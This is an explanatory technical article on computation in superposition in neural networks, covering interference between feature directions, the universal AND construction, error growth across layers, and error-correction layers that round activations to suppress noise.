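# Noise suppression as a requirement for computation in superposition

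## What is computation in superposition, and where does its noise come from?

Computation in superposition is a way for a neural network to compute more functions than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of them. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks run. It extends the older idea of superposition, which covers only how a network stores information. Values that share neurons interfere with one another, so every value a later layer reads is slightly wrong. Since 2024, several theorists have argued that a deep network must remove these errors as it computes.

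### Features, directions and overlaps

A layer of d neurons turns an input into d numbers, the activations, which together form one vector in a space of d dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Features here are boolean, either on (1) or off (0). Each has a feature direction, the vector that goes into the activations when the feature is on. If features 3, 17 and 402 are on and all others are off, the activation vector is

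a = φ₃ + φ₁₇ + φ₄₀₂,

where φ₃ is the direction of feature 3, and so on. A network that represents m features has m such directions, and at most s of them contribute on any one input.

To recover feature 17 from this sum, a later layer takes the dot product of a with a readout vector r₁₇, and adds a constant if that helps. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, φ₁₇ can serve as its own readout vector. Its dot product with itself is 1 and with every other direction is 0, so the result is exactly 1 when feature 17 is on and exactly 0 when it is off.

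However, a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. Once m exceeds d, some directions must overlap, so the readout of feature 17 also picks up a little of features 3 and 402. This error is called interference, or noise. It comes from superposition, in which a model represents m features along nearly perpendicular directions in fewer than m dimensions. Large language models seem to have far more features than dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which the researchers who made the count thought was probably orders of magnitude too low.

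The standard picture of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. The network's output passed through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the features were often on together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

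Sparsity matters so much because features that are rarely on are rarely on together, and the pentagon shows what can go wrong when they are. When a single feature is on, its own readout is 1. The other four readouts are the dot products between its corner and theirs, which are 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding −0.31 before a ReLU removes all four errors, and rescaling restores the true value. When two features that are not neighbours are on, their directions partly cancel, and the sum points exactly at the corner between them. The feature at that corner is off but has a readout of 0.62, while the two that are on have readouts of 0.19 each, so the same ReLU passes the wrong feature and blocks both right ones.

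Interference is less of a problem in larger layers. For example, a layer with d = 1,000 neurons might represent m = 10,000 features, with s = 20 active at a time. These sizes fit the regime that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features (here about 4 × 10⁶¹). Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a dot product that is typically 1/√d, or about 0.03, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A better arrangement would hardly help, because the Welch bound says that the root-mean-square overlap of 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions is at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions.

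The readout of a feature that is off adds up 20 such overlaps. Their signs are mixed, so the sum grows only with the square root of their number, and the feature reads about 0.14 above or below 0. A feature that is on reads 1 with an error of about the same size. A cutoff at 0.5 classifies nearly every feature correctly, though about two of the almost 10,000 absent features should exceed it on a typical input. If half of all the features were on, the error would be around 2.2 and the readings would be worthless.

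Once training has fixed the feature directions, the same input always produces the same interference, so the only randomness is in the choice of directions. Some inputs produce much larger errors than the typical one. If the 20 active features are those whose directions overlap most with feature 17's, their contributions no longer cancel, and feature 17 reads about 2 while it is off. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that with linear readouts, the number of features can still be exponential in the width d, but d must grow nearly as the square of the number active at once. With nonlinear recovery, d need only grow in proportion to the number active. The paper also shows that each feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readouts, although the directions themselves may overlap more.

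### Storing features and computing with them

Storing features is of little use unless the network can also compute with them. A network that represents "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" will at some point need to compute "this text is a French recipe", which is a new function of the two. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than the layer has neurons, by sharing the neurons among them. According to *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), researchers now understand representation in superposition fairly well, but computation in superposition much less.

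Elhage and colleagues had already shown a small case of computation in superposition. They trained a network to output the absolute value of each of many inputs, which could be positive or negative. Computing this for one input takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared its neurons among features, and several neurons jointly produced each output. From this and their other toy models, they conjectured that real networks are, in effect, noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones.

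A layer can store far more features than it can compute. According to Adler and Shavit, representing m features takes on the order of log m neurons, while computing m features, each the AND of a chosen pair, takes at least on the order of √(m log m). In their argument, the weights have to encode which pairs the network combines. This takes on the order of m log m bits, and a layer of d neurons has only about d² weights. With a constant number of bits per weight, d neurons can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features.

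This ceiling would hold even without interference. Interference affects whether a later layer can use what an earlier one computed.

### When a result can serve as an input

Activations can contain a feature in a weak or a strong sense, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define both. A feature is *weakly linearly represented*, or linearly separable, if some readout gives a higher number on every input where the feature is on than on any input where it is off. The definition does not ask for a gap between the two groups. Features are *ε-linearly represented* if there are readouts such that

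|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every feature k and every input x,

where f_k(x) is the true value, 0 or 1. Every reading then lands within ε of the right answer. This is a strict standard. The random directions of the 1,000-dimensional example fail it for any ε below a half, since a typical input already puts two absent features above 0.5. Elhage and colleagues used a looser one, in which a ReLU cleans up each readout and only the average squared error counts.

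The AND of two features shows why the stricter definition is useful. Let the activations be points (x₁, x₂) in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Feature 1 is on when x₁ is positive and feature 2 when x₂ is positive, so both are linearly separable. The AND should be 1 at (0.001, 0.5), where both features are on, and 0 at (−0.001, 0.5), where only feature 2 is on, although the points are only 0.002 apart. An MLP layer, which applies a linear map and then a ReLU at each neuron, has a finite maximum slope. Whatever its weights, two such points can be close enough together that their outputs are almost the same. So no MLP layer, however wide, can compute the AND to within ε everywhere in the square if ε is below a half.

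For the square, Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that no MLP layer can make the AND linearly separable. This looks like a slip, because the smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both features are on, and three neurons compute it without error as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). But the layer cannot create a gap between on and off, so the next layer has the same difficulty.

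If the two features are instead ε-linearly represented, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(r₁·a + r₂·a − 1). The result is within 2ε of 1 when both features are on, and between 0 and 2ε otherwise. Because the output is again close to 0 or 1, another neuron can use it, but the error may have doubled, which matters if many more layers follow.

Without any nonlinearity, the expression (f₁ + f₂)/2 − 1/4 approximates the AND of two features with an error of exactly 1/4 in every case. This error matters when later computation depends on the result. Suppose that the network needs the number of true statements among "1 and 2 are both on" and "3 and 4 are both on". Adding the two linear readings gives half the number of active features minus one half, regardless of how the features are paired. The sum is therefore 1/2 both when only features 1 and 2 are on, where the right answer is 1,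 and when only features 1 and 3 are on, where it is 0. No linear readout can get the error below 1/4 in every case, so in this small example lowering the error and computing the AND are the same operation.

### The universal AND

Hänni and colleagues build their theory on a task they call the universal AND. Given m boolean inputs, at most s of which are on, the network must make the AND of every pair readable after a single layer, using as few neurons as possible. The naive solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes the AND exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For m = 1,000, that takes 499,500 neurons. Nearly all of them output zero at any one time, since five active features, for example, make only ten active pairs.

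Their alternative connects each input to each neuron at random, with a small probability p and a weight of 1. Each neuron also has a constant of −1, so it outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, and stays at zero when fewer than two are on. A single active neuron doesn't show which pair is on, because any two of its inputs could have activated it. The readout for a particular pair resolves this by averaging over all the neurons that both inputs feed.

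Some round numbers, which are not from the paper, make the mechanism easier to follow. Let there be 10,000 neurons for the 1,000 inputs, with p = 0.05. Each feature feeds about 500 neurons and each pair shares about 25. A third feature also feeds some of those 25, on average 1.25 of them. The readout for the pair then gives these average values:

| Which features are on | Readout for the pair | Right answer |
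|---|---|---|
| Both members, nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Both members and one other feature | 1.05 | 1 |
| One member and one other feature | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two other features, neither member | 0.0025 | 0 |

So a fiftieth of the neurons is enough for the computation, but the results contain small errors. These errors are also interference, but they arise in a new place, the neurons that the pair shares with other active features. They grow with the number of active features.

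Some cases are worse than average. There are about 500 million ways to add a third feature to one of the 499,500 pairs, and in a few of them the third feature feeds many of the pair's 25 shared neurons. An ε-linear representation has to cover those cases too. In their proof, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, so that every pair shares about log⁴m neurons, enough for the chance fluctuations to average out. The remaining error is of the order s²·log²m/√d when at least one member of the pair is on, and s³·log⁴m/d when neither is. For a fixed s, both errors fall below ε once the width reaches the order of log⁸m/ε².

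For very large m, this greatly reduces the width needed, since powers of log m grow far more slowly than the number of pairs. At ordinary sizes, it may not reduce the width. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, log⁸m is about five million for m = 1,000, ten times the width of the naive solution. The authors list the asymptotic nature of their results as a limitation. The proof shows that sharing works in principle. The 10,000 neurons in the example would do well on most inputs, but without any guarantee for the rest.

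This specific wiring isn't necessary. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no constants represents the universal AND, at a width of order 1/ε² up to powers of log m. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. This complicates interpretability, because a researcher may find the AND of two features in a network's activations even though the network never uses it. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a small network trained on the task also learned a dense solution, in which every neuron helps to compute every output, rather than one with sparse random subsets.

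So far the inputs have been clean, with one number per feature. Inside a deep network the inputs are also in superposition, so a neuron has to read each of its features out of the activations before it can count them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a neuron in the sparse construction takes input from about m/√d features, and each reading is off by about √(s/d). The errors add up to roughly √(ms)/d^(3/4), which must stay well below 1 or the neuron will be active when it should be silent. That requires a width above the order of (ms)^(2/3). The layer with d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and s = 20 is too narrow. Each neuron would read about 316 features with an error of about 0.14 each, for a total of about 2.5, and would often be active even when none of its pairs was on. By this estimate the layer would need several thousand neurons.

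The 2024 paper gives two different widths for inputs in superposition. Its abstract gives a width of order m^(2/3), which matches the estimate above for a fixed s. Its Theorem 2 gives order √m, but the proof sketch supports this only with a remark about tracking the error terms carefully, and the smaller exponent is hard to reconcile with the sparse construction. According to the paper, the random Gaussian layer does better than either, because it works for any m that is polynomial in d, provided that the activation vectors all have nearly the same length.

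Later work has settled on the larger exponent for layers used in sequence. Adler and Shavit give a width of m^(2/3) for m outputs, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives the equivalent statement that d neurons can emulate circuits of width d^(3/2). According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the widths of such constructions depend on how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are and whether the outputs have to feed a further computation. Feeding a further computation is the demanding condition, because the layer passes on its interference along with its results.

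Must a deep network that computes in superposition therefore remove the interference as it goes? If it does, would its outputs stay nearly constant under small changes to the activations and change steeply past a threshold, making the removal detectable from outside?

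## Why would the noise grow from layer to layer?

Interference does little harm in a shallow network, where a cutoff at 0.5 still classifies nearly every feature correctly. The case for noise suppression is about depth, and it runs as follows:

1. Each layer that computes on features in superposition adds new interference and passes on some of the error it received.
2. Over many layers these errors build up. Once they reach 0.5, a feature that is off can look the same as one that is on.
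3. No linear map can remove the errors, so a deep network needs a nonlinear step that does.

The claim about linear maps has a short proof. The claims about growth are less certain because the theory gives only upper limits on the error, which can rise with depth even if the error itself stays small.

### What one layer does to the error

Hänni and colleagues give a limit for a single layer in their Theorem 14, which covers the universal AND with random Gaussian weights. The inputs are in superposition, their readouts are off by at most ε, and the activation vectors all have nearly the same length, about √s. Let μ be the largest overlap between two feature directions. The readouts for the ANDs then have an error of at most the order of

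max( sμ, √s·ε, √(s/d) ),

up to constants and powers of log d. Only the middle term depends on the old error, and the other two are fresh interference. The overlaps between directions do not build up in the same way. By the same theorem, the new directions overlap by at most the larger of μ and 1/√d, again up to logarithms.

The factor √s arises because the ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero. A neuron can detect that two features are on together only if its total input is close enough to zero for the pair to move it across zero. Each active feature adds a random positive or negative amount to that input, so the total typically has size √s, and only about one neuron in √s is close enough. This weakens the signal for the AND by a factor of √s, and scaling the signal back up to 1 scales up the errors too.

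The theorem's statement and proof do not quite match. The last line of the proof leaves out the division by the weakened signal, and without it the factor on the old error is 1. Restoring it gives √s, as in the theorem, but makes the last term larger than √(s/d). The bound is also too loose to be a good guide to how fast errors really grow at ordinary sizes. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.18, so with 20 features on, sμ is about 3.5, well above the signal of 1.

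A simpler layer gives a better idea. Hänni and colleagues took their proof idea from a layer whose neurons square their inputs, and for that layer the average over many neurons has an exact formula. If each direction serves as its own readout, the reading for the pair of features k and l is

(φ_k · a)(φ_l · a) + ½ (φ_k · φ_l) |a|².

If the activation vectors all have the same length, the second term is the same for every input, so a constant in the readout can cancel it, leaving the product of the two old readings. If each of those readings is too high by 0.1 and both features are on, the product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the error has about doubled. If only one feature is on, the product is 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, and the error is about the same as before. If neither is on, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the error is a tenth of what it was.

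Noise growth within the layer varies from pair to pair. The AND operation suppresses noise for pairs with neither member on, which are the great majority. The remaining errors are in pairs with at least one member on, and they grow by a factor between 1 and 2. Similarly, the error of the single ReLU neuron for the AND is at most twice that of its inputs.

The layer also adds fresh noise, because a finite number of neurons gives only an approximate average. For a pair that is off, the typical deviation is about 0.87·s/√d. With five features on, keeping the deviation to 0.05 takes about 7,500 neurons, and halving it takes four times as many.

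### How errors add up over many layers

A simple recursion shows how much the accumulated error depends on the growth factor, c. The inputs have no error, and each layer multiplies the error it receives by c and adds 0.05 of its own. For comparison, the table includes a case in which the errors from different layers are independent. These errors add in quadrature (their squares add) because positive and negative errors partly cancel.

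| How the old error carries over | Error after layers 1 to 4 | When it reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (c = 2) | 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.75 | Passes it at layer 4 |
| Stays the same (c = 1) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | Layer 10 |
| Stays the same, errors independent | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10 | Layer 100 |
| Halves (c = 0.5) | 0.05, 0.075, 0.088, 0.094 | Never, settles at 0.1 |

Language models have from about a dozen to somewhat more than a hundred layers. Suppression would be essential in all these models if errors doubled at each layer, but most could do without it, at least by this measure, if errors stayed the same size and were independent.

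For the AND constructions, the theory supports c = 2 as a worst case. The error doubles when both features are on and their errors have the same sign, so it keeps doubling only if the circuit meets that condition at every layer. Taken at face value, the factor √s in Theorem 14 would be about 4.5 with 20 features on, and the error would pass 0.5 at layer 3. Even when the factor in a limit of this type is 1, the limit leaves out constants and powers of log d, which multiply at every layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore describe the growth as "potentially" exponential. They do not prove that it happens, and they insert their cleaning layers to rule it out.

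It is harder to tell how much independence helps. Within one layer, independence is a reasonable assumption, for the same reason that overlaps of mixed sign partly cancel in a single readout. A comment on *Circuits in Superposition*, a post that extends the theory from logic gates to whole small networks, makes the same point about the unwanted terms in a hidden neuron's input.

The assumption of independent errors is weaker between layers. Suppose one layer computes "f and g" and "f and h", and the next computes the AND of the two results. Both results contain the error in f, so their AND receives it twice, with the same sign. A deep circuit cannot avoid such repetition for long when only s features are on at a time. Even when the two inputs to each AND have fully independent errors, the error can grow exponentially. If both inputs are on, their squared errors add, so the error grows by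 a factor of √2 per layer and passes 0.5 at layer 7.

The figure of 100 layers is also for a typical feature. The largest of 10,000 independent errors is usually almost four times the typical one, so after seven layers, when the typical error in the independent case is 0.13, the worst is already near 0.5. This matters for an ε-linear representation, which requires every feature to be accurate, but not for a network that can tolerate a few wrong ones.

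The recursion also shows how much suppression a network would need. The error settles at 0.05/(1 − c), which is below 0.5 as long as c is below 0.9, so removing slightly more than a tenth of the inherited error at each layer would be enough. Not every layer has to suppress noise. If one layer doubles the error, a cleaning layer after it can keep the total below 0.5 by cutting the error to less than 45% of its size, provided the cleaning adds little noise.

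### Why a linear map cannot remove the noise

Multiplying the activations by a matrix that filters out noise cannot bring c below 1 if the later readouts are already as good as possible. Suppose a matrix L turns the activations a into La, and a later layer applies a readout r. The result is r · (La) = (Lᵀr) · a, which is another linear readout of the original activations. Any linear readout available after the map was therefore available before it, and the same holds for any number of linear maps in a row.

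A linear map can discard noise that lies in unused dimensions, but with 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, no dimensions are unused. The interference in feature 17's readout is part of features 3 and 402, so a map that removed it would also damage them.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a lower limit on the average interference of even the best linear readouts, using a proof that is standard in the mathematics of overlapping vectors. Let M be the table with m rows and m columns whose entry M_kj = r_k · φ_j is how strongly the readout of feature k responds when only feature j is on. The diagonal entries are each readout's response to its own feature, and all the others are cross-talk.

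The readouts first have to be scaled so that each responds with exactly 1 to its own feature. Otherwise, shrinking the readouts could make the cross-talk arbitrarily small, but the signal would shrink as well. The paper illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If the readouts respond with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 to their own features, the cross-talk is at most 0.05, but after rescaling it is 0.5. For the same reason, a layer that halves all its activations has not achieved c = 0.5.

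The proof then takes four steps:

1. The table M is the product of an m × d matrix of readouts and a d × m matrix of directions. All its information passes through d numbers, so its rank is at most d, and it has at most d nonzero singular values σ₁, …, σ_d. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes.
2. The diagonal of M consists of m ones, so it adds up to m. The sum of a matrix's diagonal is never larger than the sum of its singular values, so σ₁ + … + σ_d ≥ m.
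3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (σ₁ + … + σ_d)² is at most d times the sum of the σᵢ². The sum of the σᵢ² equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of M, which must therefore be at least m²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for m of this total. The remaining m(m − 1) entries share at least m²/d − m, so their mean square is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the floor on mean-square cross-talk is 0.0009, or a root-mean-square of 0.030. The Welch bound gave the same number for the overlaps of the directions, but this floor holds for every choice of linear readouts. The pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* reaches the floor exactly. Its overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 have a mean square of 0.375, and the formula gives 3/8 for m = 5 and d = 2.

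*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports that random directions had mean-square cross-talk within 0.05% of the floor at every size compared with real models. The paper also examined 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders, which estimate a model's features by rewriting its activations as short lists of active directions, and 16 from MLP output matrices. Even with the best linear readouts, all 40 had more cross-talk than random directions, between 0.6% and 20% above the floor. As far as these sets reflect the features that the models use, real models therefore seem to have no special arrangement that avoids the problem.

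When s features are on, their cross-talk adds up. The paper shows that for a random set of s active features, the mean squared error per reading is at least

s(m − s)(m − d) / (m·d·(m − 1)).

With 20 of the 10,000 features on, this gives a typical error of at least 0.134. Using random directions as their own readouts already gives an error of about 0.14, so better linear readouts could barely reduce it.

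A nonlinear layer can remove errors that have built up over earlier layers, but only down to about the floor, because its outputs are again m features in d neurons and the next layer again takes linear readings of them. In the recursion, the nonlinear layer can lower c, but the fresh noise never goes to zero.

### Values and on/off states

The floor applies to the values of the readings, but a network may not need those values. If features are either on or off, it is enough to identify which ones are on, and a threshold can do that exactly even when every reading is slightly wrong.

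Let the directions have length 1, and let inherited noise change each reading by at most ν. Each of the s active features changes the reading of any other feature by at most μ. An inactive feature therefore reads at most sμ + ν, and an active one reads at least 1 − (s − 1)μ − ν. If sμ + ν is below ½, every inactive feature reads below ½ and every active feature reads above it, so a cutoff at ½ makes no mistakes. Interference and inherited noise both count toward this limit, so the more interference there is, the less inherited noise the network can tolerate.

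This condition is very strict if it has to guarantee a correct result for every input. With a largest overlap of 0.18, the guarantee covers at most two active features, even without inherited noise. The threshold does far better on typical inputs, where the overlaps partly cancel. With 10 active features, the typical error is 0.1, so a reading has to be off by five times that amount to cross the cutoff. This should happen to at least one of the 10,000 features on only about 3 inputs in 1,000. On the rest, the threshold recovers the exact list of active features, even though no linear readout could bring the typical error in the values below about 0.095.

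The gap between recovering values and recovering on/off states persists at much larger scales. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* considers m = d² features with random directions in d dimensions, such as a million features in 1,000 dimensions. For large d, a threshold recovers a random set of s active features with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰, as long as s is below a constant times d/log d. For the same inputs, every linear readout has a mean squared error of at least the order of s/d. The probability is over both the random directions and the random set of active features, so the result guarantees nothing about a particular trained network.

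A threshold works only if the cross-talk is spread over many features, so that no small group of them can push a reading past the cutoff. Low average cross-talk does not guarantee this. If 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions share perpendicular directions, two features to each, the mean-square cross-talk is exactly at the floor, at 0.0005, because each feature overlaps with only one of the 1,999 others. But that overlap is complete, so no readout of any kind can tell the two features apart.

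Removing noise with a threshold also requires a gap between on and off. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.1 might be noise or a faintly active feature, and a threshold that removes the noise also removes the feature. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that if active features can be arbitrarily weak, no cutoff on a linear readout can separate on from off, however the directions are arranged. Asking whether a cutoff can separate them therefore makes sense only if active features have a minimum strength. The argument for noise suppression is thus strongest for features that are boolean or nearly so.

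For boolean features, a threshold is the kind of nonlinear step the argument requires. If a network had the exact list of active features, it could add up their directions again and get activations without any inherited error. But writing out that list takes one neuron per feature, or 10,000 neurons in the example, and superposition is useful only because it avoids this. A practical cleaning layer therefore has to apply its thresholds while the features still share neurons.

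## How does an error-correction layer work?

Hänni and colleagues designed a cleaning layer, called an error-correction layer, that applies its thresholds to neurons the features share. It returns the same on/off features with less interference. The layer moves each feature from its old direction to a new one, which consists of a small random set of neurons, and rounds the total at every neuron to a whole number. Rounding can remove the noise because, if every reading were exact, each neuron would receive a sum of ones and minus ones, which is always a whole number.

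### The four steps

1. **Read.** A dot product with each old direction φ_k gives a reading of feature k.
2. **Write.** Each feature sends its reading to a random set of neurons, with a weight of +1 to some and −1 to others. A given feature feeds a given neuron with probability p = 1/√(ds), and both signs are equally likely.
3. **Round.** Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
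4. **Rescale.** The layer divides the result by (d/s)^(1/4), which gives the new directions a length of about 1.

The first two steps are linear, so a single d × d matrix carries out both. The layer never computes the m readings separately, so it doesn't need one neuron per feature.

In the earlier example, with d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and s = 20, the probability p is about 0.007. Each feature feeds about 7 neurons, and each neuron takes input from about 71 features. With only 20 features on, about 87% of the neurons have no active feature feeding them, so their correct total is 0. Another 12% have exactly one active feature and should receive 1 or −1.

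A later layer reads feature 17 by averaging the outputs of its 7 neurons, after flipping the sign of those with a weight of −1. If feature 17 is on and no other active feature feeds any of these neurons, the reading is exactly 1. If feature 402 is also on and feeds one of the seven with the opposite sign, that neuron's total is 0 and the reading falls to 6/7, or about 0.86.

The choice of p keeps such overlaps rare. On average, an active feature shares about one neuron in total with the other active features, and one shared neuron changes the feature's reading by √(s/d), or 0.14. The new directions therefore interfere about as much as ordinary random directions would.

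### The staircase

The rounding function is a staircase made of ReLUs. One step is

round(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises with a slope of 3, and stays at 1 from x = 2/3 onwards. A copy shifted by 1 adds the step from 1 to 2, and two mirror images add the steps down to −2. Each neuron of the layer thus takes eight ReLUs, a constant factor that the asymptotic results ignore.

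If the correct total at a neuron is 1, the staircase has these effects:

| Total that arrives | Output | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The layer removes errors below 1/3, shrinks those between 1/3 and 1/2, and enlarges those above 1/2. If the error is 2/3 or more, the layer outputs the wrong whole number.

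Widening the flat parts of the function makes the parts between them steeper. A continuous function that stays flat for 1/3 on either side of every whole number has to climb a full unit in the remaining 1/3, so its slope there must average 3. If the flat parts extended 0.45 on either side, the average slope would be 10. The prediction that networks with error correction have activation plateaus is based on the same shape.

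### Too much interference at a neuron

The staircase acts on a neuron's total, which includes errors from every feature that feeds the neuron, even the absent ones. In the example, the total combines 71 readings, each typically off by 0.14. If all these errors added in the same direction, the total would be off by about 10. The construction prevents this by drawing the random signs independently of the errors, so the total is typically off by √71 × 0.14, or about 1.2.

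That is still far above 1/3, so the layer fails at this size. Most neurons round to the wrong number, and the error in a feature's reading rises from 0.14 to more than 0.4. Each reading's error would have to be at most about 0.04 for the total error to typically stay within 1/3, and about 0.01 for nearly all 1,000 neurons to stay within that range.

Comparing the correction layer with a network that has a separate threshold unit for each output shows how much of the difficulty comes from sharing neurons. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions the activations need in such a network, for random directions and random inputs. Recovering all the features at once takes about s(√(2 ln s) + √(2 ln m))² dimensions, which is about 900 in the example. So 1,000 dimensions are roughly enough for a network with 10,000 threshold units, but the correction layer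 has only 1,000 shared neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove their result for large d, where the errors are smaller. If each reading is off by √(s/d), the total at a neuron is typically off by

√(m/d) × (s/d)^(1/4).

With ten features per dimension and 20 of them on, this falls below 1/3 only at very large widths:

| Width d | Features m | Features per neuron | Typical error of the total | Neurons off by more than 1/3 |
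|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 71 | 1.19 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 707 | 0.38 | 38% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 2,236 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 10 million | 100 million | 7,071 | 0.12 | 0.5% |

These widths are far beyond those of language models. Connecting each feature to 7 neurons instead of 71 would reduce the typical error at a width of 100,000 from 0.38 to 0.12, but each shared neuron would then change a feature's reading by 1/7 instead of 1/71. The construction in the proof keeps worst-case overlaps small but needs large widths, and a trained network might balance the two differently. The table is therefore evidence about this construction, not about what a trained network of ordinary width can do.

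### Collisions

The staircase ends at 2 and −2, so it also returns the wrong number when the active features at a neuron add up to 3 or more, or to −3 or less. This takes at least three active features, because two can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, which are all steps of the staircase.

Three active features rarely share a neuron. The probability of this at any one neuron is of order (s/d)^(3/2), and in the example only about one input in ten has a neuron that three active features share with the same sign. The proof assumes that s is below d^(1/3), so these collisions change a feature's reading by at most about one neuron's share, up to logarithmic factors.

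The proof counts every such change as an error, but the cutoff makes the readouts of the three features more accurate. If each feature feeds 7 neurons and all three share one, each is read as 8/7 with the cutoff at 2 and 9/7 without it. Interference at the neurons is thus the more serious problem, and it limits how many features the layer can handle.

### Resetting the noise to a floor

Theorem 21 combines the two bounds. If every incoming reading is off by less than about

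d^(1/4) / (m^(1/2) s^(1/4)),

then every outgoing reading is off by at most about √(s/d). Both figures leave out powers of log d. The condition on the incoming error keeps the totals at the neurons within 1/3 of the correct values, and for this purpose it is stricter than necessary by a factor of √s.

When every neuron rounds correctly and there are no collisions of three, the layer outputs exactly the sum of the active features' new directions. The size of the outgoing error therefore does not depend on the size of the incoming error. Overlaps between the new directions still cause some error, so the layer resets the noise to a floor instead of removing it entirely.

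Lemma 7, the short version of the result, states that a correction layer divides incoming interference of order 1/√d, up to powers of log d, by a large factor. This cannot hold for every smaller error, because a few layers in a row could then push the interference below the lower limit for linear readouts of m features in d dimensions. The lemma is consistent with that limit only if the incoming error exceeds it by at least the same factor. A second correction layer directly after the first would not reduce the interference further.

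The layer is therefore useful only for errors between the floor and the limit in Theorem 21. For d = 10,000, with s and all constants set to 1, the floor is 0.01. With 10,000 features, the limit is 0.1, so the layer can correct errors up to ten times the floor. With 100,000 features, the limit is about 0.03, and with a million it is 0.01, the same as the floor.

This is where the capacity of the construction comes from. A layer with incoming errors of 1/√d works only if

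1/√d < d^(1/4)/m^(1/2), or m^(1/2) < d^(3/4), or m < d^(3/2).

For d = 1,000, the correction layer described by Hänni and colleagues can handle about 32,000 features. In an appendix, they suggest that networks can probably compute with about d² features, close to the limit set by the number of weights. That would be a million features, about 30 times as many.

### Alternating correction with computation

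Theorem 8 uses the error-correction layer to emulate deep circuits. Each circuit has L levels of m values, with at most s values on at any level, and each gate has at most two inputs. Two network layers emulate each level. The first computes the gates in superposition, as the universal AND does, but only for the pairs that the circuit uses. The second corrects the errors. The network has depth 2L and a width of order m^(2/3)·s², up to powers of log m.

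The exponent 2/3 comes from solving the limit m < d^(3/2) for d. The factor s² allows for the larger error, of order s/√d, that a layer of ANDs leaves. Substituting this error into the condition of Theorem 21 gives a width of order m^(2/3)·s^(5/3), slightly less than the theorem provides.

Correction keeps the error from building up. Suppose a correction layer with a floor of 0.05 follows every AND layer in the earlier recursion with doubling errors. The error then rises to 0.15 after each AND and returns to 0.05 after each correction. This can continue for any number of levels, provided the layer can correct an error of 0.15.

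The theorem covers only circuits whose depth is at most a power of m, because each layer has a small chance of failure. Hänni and colleagues show that this chance is "negligible", which in complexity theory means that it falls faster than any power of 1/m. The sum of these chances stays negligible over a polynomial number of layers, but not over an exponential number.

The same paper also gives a construction that needs no error correction because it computes the whole circuit in a single layer. Each output of a circuit of depth L depends on at most 2^L inputs, so it is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs. This works for shallow circuits, but the required width grows exponentially with depth, and a circuit of depth 10 needs ANDs of up to 1,024 inputs. Alternating computation layers with error-correction layers avoids this growth in width by making the network deeper.

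The AND layer with random Gaussian weights works only if all the activation vectors have nearly the same length. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a two-layer "norm balancer", which estimates the length of the activation vector from the sum of many randomly weighted ReLUs and then adds enough of a fixed random vector to bring every input to the same length. They suggest that real networks may plausibly share properties with the AND and correction layers, but they do not include the norm balancer in this suggestion. The sparse construction behind Theorem 8 does not use a norm balancer.

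Adler and Shavit use a simpler method than the staircase to stop the noise. Their construction guarantees that intended ones come out at 3/4 or more and intended zeros at 1/4 or less, so a threshold between layers turns them all into exact ones and zeros. It tolerates errors of up to 1/4, close to the staircase's 1/3, and also keeps noise from adding up with depth.

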